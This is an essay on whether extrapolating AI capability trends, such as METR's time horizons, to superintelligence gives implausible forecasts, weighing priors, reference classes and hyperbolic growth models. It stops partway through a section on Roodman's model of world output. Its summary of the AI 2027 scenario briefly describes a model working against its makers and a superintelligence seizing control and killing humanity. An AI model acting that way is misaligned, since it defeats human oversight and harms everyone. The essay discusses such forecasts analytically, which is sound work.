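# Why extending AI trends to superintelligence gives implausible scenarios, and whether that counts against them

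## From a measured trend to a superintelligence scenario

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has announced such a system, so forecasts of its arrival usually rely on extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data beyond the range in which people observed it. Several measures of AI progress have climbed steeply for years. Extending them far enough leads to machines that do the research needed to build better machines, and soon afterwards to a world that most people find implausible.

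The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks this outlook into three claims about the next few years: AI will automate most of the work of building AI; the resulting feedback will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people; and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade. Williams doubts the speed and the scale, but he thinks persuasive arguments and plausible extrapolations support the outlook, which makes it awkward to dismiss. The further a forecaster extends the trends, the stranger the result gets, and it is not obvious whether the strangeness counts against the forecast, points to a broken model, or only reflects what people are used to.

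Most forecasts of this kind follow the same steps. The forecaster fits a curve to a measured quantity and marks a threshold on it that is supposed to represent human-level research ability. The forecaster then adds a feedback step, in which AI improves AI, and finishes with a story about the consequences.

### The quantity and the curve

The best-known quantity is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, then near the frontier, had a horizon of around 110 minutes.

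The method has two stages, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and the original paper set out. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, L. It then runs an AI on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success:

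p(L) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log L))

The 50% horizon is the length at which a = b·log L. METR estimates this horizon for many models, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date, and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives a doubling time of d months. A forecaster extrapolates from a horizon H₀ by computing H₀ × 2^(12y/d) for a date y years ahead.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though people often misread it as meaning that the AI works alone for that long. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons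 also vary with the kind of work. In a January note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and a horizon of about two minutes for one model at making coffee in the real world.

The highest readings are the least reliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks. Few of those tasks were very long, and for many of the long ones METR had estimated rather than measured how long humans take. By May 2026, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks.

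The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. Williams cites METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), for the claim that horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

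### The ladder

The table uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is inside the range Williams cites and keeps the arithmetic easy because it gives almost exactly tenfold growth per year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). It starts at 16 hours, which is the limit of METR's older test, not any model's score. A work-month is 167 hours, following METR's convention, and a work-year is twelve work-months. The third column shows growth from the same start with the older seven-month doubling time.

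| Years on | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Standing of the faster figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | Edge of reliable measurement in May 2026 |
| 1 | 160 hours, about a work-month | 52 hours | Extended |
| 2 | 1,600 hours, most of a work-year | About a work-month | Extended |
| 3 | 8 work-years | 3.4 work-months | Extended, and the meaning is unsettled |
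| 4 | 80 work-years | 11 work-months | Longer than a human career |
| 5 | 800 work-years | 3 work-years | Longer than any human life |

Only the shortest task lengths on this ladder are based on measurement. As of March 2026, the test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to an analysis of modelling choices by METR (2026). The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measurement is therefore approaching the work-month, but it relies on estimated task lengths there, as the older test did for most of its longer tasks. Everything from the work-year upward is extrapolated from the trend line.

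An error in the starting point matters little. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than measured, every milestone arrives about four months later. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it compounds. After five years, the two columns differ by a factor of more than 250. The past data also do not settle which curve to draw. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit METR's measurements equally well but give very different forecasts.

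Successive increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has comparable data on the increase from a work-month to a work-year.

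At longer horizons, it is less clear what the number means. A three-year horizon, the example in METR's January note, could mean that the AI can stand in for a person on a three-year project with a manager giving the usual feedback, or that it can do the project with no supervision. METR's data does not show which reading is right, because every task in its test is self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a human, whereas most human work that takes months is collaborative. In the note, METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

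By the fourth year the definition itself fails. A horizon is the time a skilled human takes, and no human has 80 working years to give. A team might do the job faster, but METR counts only work that people cannot trivially split into independent pieces: a thousand one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. "800 work-years" is what the formula returns. It is hard to say what an AI would have to do to show that it had got there. (Even the lower rungs may flatter the machines, since Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts benchmark-based estimates at 33 times the horizon OpenAI finds in its own internal work.)

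### The threshold and the feedback step

To get from a long horizon to superintelligence, a forecaster has to say what horizon length corresponds to an AI that can do AI research, and this is largely a matter of judgment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The more advanced milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. For a while the group tied the coding milestone to a time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his requirement from a three-year horizon at 80% reliability to a one-year horizon, because Claude Opus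 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, that change brings the milestone forward by less than six months.

A worse difficulty is that there may be no right horizon to pick. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered it unclear which horizon matches an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They had also come to prefer a different measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The threshold also comes much sooner if growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks. METR's January note points out that the group's setting for this feature alone could move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to set it with.

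Research also takes more than the ability to work for a long time. As part of its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

The feedback step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Until recently this was the most speculative step. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, and Cotra (2026) worked through its implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and judged that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.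 The public version of the investigation leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster algorithms must improve. Capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If overall progress becomes twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. They must improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

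Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses the present boost to labour is around tenfold, with a lot of room for error, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

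Faster research then yields better models, which speed up research again. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds in this way, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result depends on both the compounding and the assumption that the trend can simply be extended.

### AI 2027

A scenario is a dated, detailed story of how events might unfold, whereas a forecast may cover only one event. The best-known scenario about superintelligence is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander is a blogger. They and three co-authors drew on trend extrapolation, some 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems go from clumsy assistants in 2025 to taking over its coding and then its research in 2027.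 Evidence then emerges that its best model is working against its makers' intentions, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues because it fears a Chinese rival, and the resulting superintelligence gains control and eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops and rebuilds its systems so that people can oversee them, and the world prospers with a small group of people in charge of the superintelligence. The race ending was written first, and the other was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The year 2027 was the co-authors' single most likely date, and their median dates were somewhat later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who include Kokotajlo, estimate that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the story's schedule.

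### What people mean by "implausible"

Many readers finish *AI 2027* and don't believe it. Their disbelief can reflect at least four different objections, and answering one may not address the others.

One objection to the superintelligence scenario is that transformations like it hardly ever happen. Williams lists this among his general reasons for scepticism, because the outlook predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within the next few years. The objection concerns the prior, the probability a person gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Someone can therefore raise it while accepting every data point METR has published. Its strength depends on which past events count as comparable.

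If a forecast implies something impossible, at least one of its premises is false, even if nobody can yet say which. A time horizon of 800 years seems to imply an impossibility, since no human can spend that long on a task. But the problem may lie in measuring AI ability in human working time, not in the AI being forecast. METR's January note mentions a good argument that an AI with fully general human-level ability would have an infinite time horizon, which sounds absurd but only means that no task would be too long for it. An extrapolation that required infinite electricity would have a serious problem, because the AI itself would be physically impossible.

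"Implausible" can also just mean unfamiliar, and judging a claim improbable for that reason is called the absurdity heuristic. Kokotajlo and colleagues grant that their scenario is unfamiliar. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and say that theirs departs further from past cases. Unfamiliarity is easy to confuse with the rarity that the objection from history relies on. Anyone can try to count how rare something has been in the past, but how familiar a forecast seems depends on the listener's experience. An engineer who directs AI agents all day and a person who has never used one may react quite differently to the same forecast.

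The last objection is that the scenario is too detailed. *AI 2027* has named models, a rivalry with China and events placed in particular months, and each added detail can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. *AI 2027* acknowledges this by calling itself "one of many possible futures". The objection is sound against the full story, but it is much weaker against the forecast that superintelligence will arrive by some date, because that forecast would be correct however superintelligence arrived, as long as it arrived by then.

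The implausibility of a superintelligence forecast is a further reason to doubt it only if it reflects information that the arguments and data do not already contain. Suppose a forecaster starts from a low prior because such large upheavals have been rare in history. After considering the horizon data, the choice of threshold and the feedback step, she arrives at a probability of 20%, which still seems ridiculous to her. If she lowers it again because upheavals are rare, she counts the same fact twice. She may be right to lower it because she suspects a mistake in the reasoning that she has not found, provided that her sense of the ridiculous has some record of detecting mistakes.

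## The view that extreme conclusions start from a low probability

People who hold this view give superintelligence within a few years a low probability before considering any benchmark results, because upheavals on that scale are rare. They can doubt the forecast without finding a mistake in it if the evidence is too weak to overcome that low probability.

The idea goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume, who asked in 1748 when a reasonable person should believe a report of a miracle. Ordinary experience counts against the miracle, and witnesses sometimes lie and are often mistaken. Hume concluded that testimony could establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. In 1980 the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a shorter version, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

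### How much evidence a low prior needs

Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating probabilities on evidence, turns Sagan's slogan into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

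The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by some date a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. To reach even odds, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999. A ratio of 100 would raise her probability to about 9%, and a ratio of 3 would raise it to about 0.3%.

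Several weaker pieces of evidence can overcome a low starting probability as well as one strong piece can, because independent likelihood ratios multiply. Three independent pieces with a ratio of ten each have a combined ratio of a thousand. Ten essays about the same METR chart are not independent, so together they provide little more evidence than the chart alone.

A newspaper report can provide a likelihood ratio far larger than a thousand. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes died, used lotteries to make this objection to Hume in 1767. A draw of six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, so the winning combination had a prior probability of about 1 in 14 million. Suppose a newspaper misprints one draw in a hundred. A misprint could produce any of about 14 million wrong combinations, so the chance of this particular misprint is about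 1 in 1.4 billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4 billion. Combined with the prior, that lets the reader be 99% sure of the result.

Suppose a friend with one ticket says she has won the jackpot. The prior is again 1 in 14 million. If one losing ticket-holder in 10,000 would say this as a joke or after misreading the ticket, the likelihood ratio is only about 10,000, and the chance that she has won is around 1 in 1,400. The newspaper report is more convincing because a false report could have given any set of numbers and would hardly ever have given those exact ones, whereas everyone who falsely claims to have won says the same thing.

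Superintelligence forecasts look more like the friend's claim. Excitement, fear and the need for funding can lead people to predict a transformation that isn't coming, and technologies that later level off often grow steeply first. We could therefore see much of the same evidence even if superintelligence were decades away. A sceptic can accept everything about the lottery and still say that the likelihood ratio here is modest.

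### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) applies this reasoning against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this growth "extraordinary", meaning that it has a low prior probability.

Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for the hypothesis. A quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Advocates therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. The growth also has to last until machines exceed humans by about as much as humans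 exceed mice.

Thorstad argues that people who predict such growth need much stronger reasons than its physical possibility or a few considerations that point towards it. Until they supply those reasons, he thinks everyone else should give the hypothesis little credence. He also has reasons to expect growth to slow, such as good ideas becoming harder to find, but the burden of proof doesn't depend on them.

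He is right that anyone who predicts hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude needs strong evidence. Most current forecasts don't require growth that extreme. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, as in the faster projection of METR's time horizons, grows a thousandfold in three years even if the doubling time never shortens. But a thousandfold longer time horizon may not amount to anything like a thousandfold gain in intelligence. Superintelligence also may not need to exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice.

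The size of the burden also depends on how low the prior is, which Thorstad doesn't specify when he states the burden. Priors of 1 in 100 and one in a million are both low, but the first needs a likelihood ratio of only 99 to reach even odds, while the second needs evidence about 10,000 times stronger.

### MacAskill and the most influential time

Another philosopher, William MacAskill, did put numbers on a prior, though for a slightly different claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) asked whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them for later. If superintelligence arrives soon and settles the whole future, people who can affect how it goes have enormous influence. He argues that anyone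 who can't believe in that much influence must also reject that story about superintelligence.

His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from everyone who will ever live. The chance of being among the m most influential people out of n is then m/n. If humanity spreads to the stars, a trillion trillion people may still be to come, and the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

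Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill estimates that a well-run randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3, and he treats a ratio of 100 as decisive. He thought the arguments for living at a critical time were mostly informal and generally didn't rest on data or extrapolated trends. Forecasters of superintelligence now have measured trends, but because those trends could change next year, they don't provide a ratio of 10 million either.

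MacAskill also distinguishes an unlikely claim from a "fishy" one. Any particular jumbled order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but onlookers who see it dealt should still believe what they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. The claim that we live at the most important moment in history is similarly fishy, because faulty reasoning would easily lead people to believe it. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he supposed that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had evidence that seemed strong that theirs was the critical time. He thought this estimate conservative, given the Reformation, the world wars and the founding of several religions. On that estimate, such evidence has a likelihood ratio of at most 100,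 which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

The most damaging reply was philosopher Toby Ord's, in the discussion under the 2019 post. Ord agreed that no available evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, but said the prior was wrong. Some events, such as human extinction or a permanent seizure of power, can happen only once, so the chance that such an event first happens in a given century should fall over time instead of being equal across the whole future.

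Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so this century's chance is about 1 in 2,000. Ord thought counting lifetimes was better than counting centuries. He estimated that a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. In his post, MacAskill had suggested a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

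MacAskill objected that Ord's rule gives wrong answers for other superlatives. Under it, the first human would have had to think it 50% likely that she was the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether the count starts with our species, with civilisation or with the industrial revolution. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength when the total population is known, because one strong person doesn't stop a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's prior gave extinction in the next century almost no chance before anyone had looked at the dangers.

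Ord's argument is the stronger one for forecasting superintelligence. Superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, so its arrival is more like his extinction example than like a contest of strength. That supports a prior that declines with time, though it doesn't show that the figure should be 1 in 20.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different problem. MacAskill gets his tiny numbers by assuming that humanity has a vast future, but many people who think this is the critical time think so because humanity might have no future. When the number of people to come, N, is uncertain, the self-sampling assumption requires the average of 1/N, and dividing 1 by the average of N usually gives a much smaller number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. The chance of being among the million most influential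 people from now on is then at least 10% of 1 million/7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

One in 77,000 is still small, but it is the chance for a single person. If the present generation is the last, it includes all of the most influential people from now on. The chance that they all belong to this generation is therefore at least 10%. A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive concerns a period, so it should not be judged by the chance for an individual.

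There is also a gap between arrival and influence. MacAskill's definition depends on what people know and can do, and he says in the 2019 post that a transformative moment would not count as exceptionally influential if people were too ignorant to steer it. Superintelligence could arrive at such a moment. His argument therefore weighs most heavily against people who expect superintelligence soon and also expect to shape the result. (Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term future, has another reply, that every alternative future is strange too.)

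### Counting by years and counting by doublings

Ord and MacAskill got such different priors because they counted different things. This is the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many sets of past cases, and the frequency of an outcome varies between sets. Economic history gives an unusually clear example.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

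| Growth mode | Doubling time | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, this was because the slow change from farming to industry was still under way.

The estimated chance of a new growth mode in the next ten years depends on whether history is measured in years or in doublings. Hanson's history contains two transitions between modes in two million years, or one per million years. If every year is equally likely to bring a transition, the chance over ten years is 1 in 100,000. Those two million years contain about 26 doublings, so there was one transition per 13 doublings. If every doubling is equally likely to bring a transition, and a doubling now takes 15 years, the chance over ten years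 is about 5%. Over a century, the two methods give 1 in 10,000 and about 40%.

The sceptic and the believer can both appeal to history, but the dates of the past transitions help somewhat in choosing between their methods. If transitions were equally likely in every year, the chance that both would fall in the last 7,000 years of two million is about 1 in 80,000. Counted in doublings of the economy, they came after about 9 and 16.5 out of 26, which is unremarkable. By the sceptic's own rule, this is strong evidence against counting by years. Hanson also suggests that the economy's size would matter because a new growth mode may be impossible below some minimum scale, or because a larger economy may get more chances to discover one.

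The 5% deserves little trust because it rests on two transitions and rough guesses about prehistoric populations. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built a statistical model of this history said the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no more illuminating than informal argument.

A new growth mode need not come from AI, although Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, named machine intelligence at human level or above as a possible source. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes from the same article, he calculated that a transition like the last two would shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

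Other reference classes are easy to find. Somebody who starts the count in 1900 sees steady growth and no transitions. A report on explosive growth from the funder Open Philanthropy addresses the objection that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record. It answers that growth has sped up considerably over history, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration. In the discussion of *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, a commenter calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", where one side cites 12,000 years of rising human prosperity and the other replies that almost every species has gone extinct.

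Uncertainty about the reference class raises very low priors. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that counting by years is right and 10% confident that counting by doublings is. Her prior for a new growth mode within ten years is 0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%. That is 1 in 200, about 500 times higher than her favoured method gives, and nearly all of it comes from the method she thinks is probably wrong. To hold a prior of 1 in 100,000, she would have to be almost certain that she had picked the right reference class. Overcoming a prior of 1 in 200 still takes a good deal of evidence, but that much evidence could exist.

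### Whether oddity still counts after the arguments

A low prior is easy to confuse with doubt based on how an idea looks from outside. In a talk about superintelligence, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that people should be suspicious of the idea partly because of its immense stakes and its resemblance to a religion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in 2017. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepts that a weird or crankish appearance is evidence against an idea, but only until the listener can examine the arguments.

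In MIRI's example, two people look vaguely like cranks. One expects UFOs to land in Greenland and can't give good reasons, while the other expects human-level AI and can. Once a listener has heard their reasons, their appearance no longer matters much. Statisticians call this screening off, meaning that the oddity of a person adds no information once the quality of their argument is known. Similarly, someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people had been wrong about flying would have lost, and would have done better to look at the engineering.

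This is a good reply to someone who uses oddity as a sign of bad reasoning. But it doesn't remove the base rate, because great upheavals have been rare in history however well an advocate argues. MIRI concedes this in its response. It starts from a low prior on living at a pivotal time, then points out that such times have occurred and that enough evidence should eventually persuade people they are in one.

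Screening off also works only as well as the listener can judge the arguments. Few people can check a model of how quickly AI research would accelerate itself, and experts miss flaws too. A commenter on the *Formalizing* post suggests that Marxist arguments for the collapse of capitalism were probably also strong and intuitive, yet capitalism kept growing. A listener who finds no flaws in an argument should still allow for ones she may have missed.

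MIRI also objects that people can use base rates against any correct but unusual view. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have replied that almost nobody ever does. People who reason like this will miss every "first", which MIRI considers acceptable when experiments are cheap but fatal otherwise. This is a good reason to take a small probability seriously when the stakes are high, but not to think the probability is larger, because for each Borlaug there may be thousands of people whose equally grand predictions are wrong.

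### Direction, speed and scale

Williams offers a narrower version of the low-prior view, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is progressing rapidly, doesn't predict that progress will soon stall, and sees no reason in principle why machines couldn't replicate human abilities.

Williams mainly argues by distinguishing the direction of AI development from its speed and scale. For example, AI could take over more and more of its own development without taking over all of it within a few years. He thinks the sceptical arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual. Even on those points he knows of no conclusive argument, so he says sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right.

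The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the separation is useful. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic is much more likely if AI will one day automate that research than if it never will, but it is weaker evidence about how soon. Suppose the finding had a 90% chance of appearing if superintelligence will arrive within three years, and a 60% chance if it will take thirty. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a sceptic who started with odds of 1 to 20 for the faster scenario should move to about 1 to 13. She can take all the evidence into account and be nearly certain that AI will eventually automate the research, yet still doubt that superintelligence will arrive within three years.

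Someone with a low prior should, however, think it unlikely that her probability will ever rise much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a person who now gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance should think it less than 10% likely that she will ever give it 10%. If she thinks it more likely than that, her probability should already be higher. Likewise, someone whose probability for superintelligence has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 10% should have given that rise a chance of at most 1 in 100. She may have seen remarkable evidence, or she may have started too low.

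## The view that an absurd result exposes a faulty model

Some critics go further than assigning a forecast a low prior and try to refute it outright. They run the forecaster's own model far enough into the future to get an impossible result, such as an infinite number of people, and conclude that the model must be wrong. This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that rejects a claim because it leads to an absurdity.

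On this view, a critic can reject a model for its absurd result without finding the mistake that produced it. A good fit to past data doesn't answer the objection, because a model can match every past observation and still predict something impossible. AI forecasts are especially open to this objection, since some rely on growth laws that reach infinity on a calculable date.

The result does have to be impossible, though. An economy that grew by 30% a year would only be strange.

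### How growth reaches infinity on a particular date

Exponential growth never reaches infinity. A quantity that doubles every year is enormous after a century but still finite. A quantity can reach infinity in a finite time only if its percentage growth rate keeps rising as it grows.

Let N be the size of the quantity, and let its growth be proportional to a power of its size:

dN/dt = a·N^(1+k)

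If k is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If k is above zero, the power is above one, and a larger N grows at a faster percentage rate. Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating from a starting size N₀ gives

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − k·g·t)^(1/k)

where g = a·N₀^k is the growth rate at the start. The bracket begins at 1 and shrinks steadily until it reaches zero at t = 1/(k·g). At that moment the formula divides by zero and N is infinite. This happens for every k above zero, and a small k only postpones it. A quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year becomes infinite after 50 years if k is 1, and after 500 years if k is 0.1.

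The same thing is easier to see with doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and together they take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. This is the same growth law with k of about 0.15, because each doubling of size raises the growth rate by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 2^0.15.

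Most of the growth comes right at the end. The quantity is a thousand times its starting size after 26 months and a million times after 35. It completes its hundredth doubling less than an hour before the 40 months are up.

### The population forecast of 1960

The most famous forecast of this kind was about people. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this formula to them, with t as the year:

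N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The model's typical error was about 7% over nearly two thousand years. It is almost exactly the case where k is 1, in which each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In the model, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026.

November 13 was also von Foerster's birthday. The fit could only place the date to within five and a half years either way, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke.

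The growth law had a serious argument behind it. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied that flies can only compete, whereas people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might get better at keeping its members alive. They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 30 years.

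The table compares the formula's results with the years when the population passed each billion, according to United Nations estimates. The last figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
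| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2011 | 12 billion | 7 billion |
| November 2022 | 45 billion | 8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years the real population was ahead of the formula. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday. But the formula had already failed by then, because it needs the growth rate to keep rising, to 2.1% a year by 1980 and 3% by 1994. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Growth was therefore too slow for the formula from 1980 at the latest, but the population stayed above the predicted total for about fifteen more years because it was already higher when growth fell behind.

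The formula failed because people began having fewer children. Through most of history, Roodman writes, a better way to grow wheat or raise sheep eventually led to more people rather than richer ones. That pattern reversed in the last century or so, and women in most of the world now have fewer children and higher living standards. Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They were right that hunger wouldn't stop the growth. A sceptic in 1960 who said that the formula had to fail because of famine would have been right that it would fail but wrong about the cause.

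Von Foerster and his colleagues probably didn't believe in their doomsday. They ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population level by holding the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads their whole paper as tongue in cheek. Von Foerster's group also pointed out that, run backwards, their formula puts the first solitary human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Despite impossible results at both ends, the formula was accurate to within about 7% for the two thousand years in between.

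### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman tested whether the economy follows a similar law, using estimates of world output (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A curve of the same family fitted the estimates very well, and it reaches infinity in 2047. On this curve, output rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037 and more than $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

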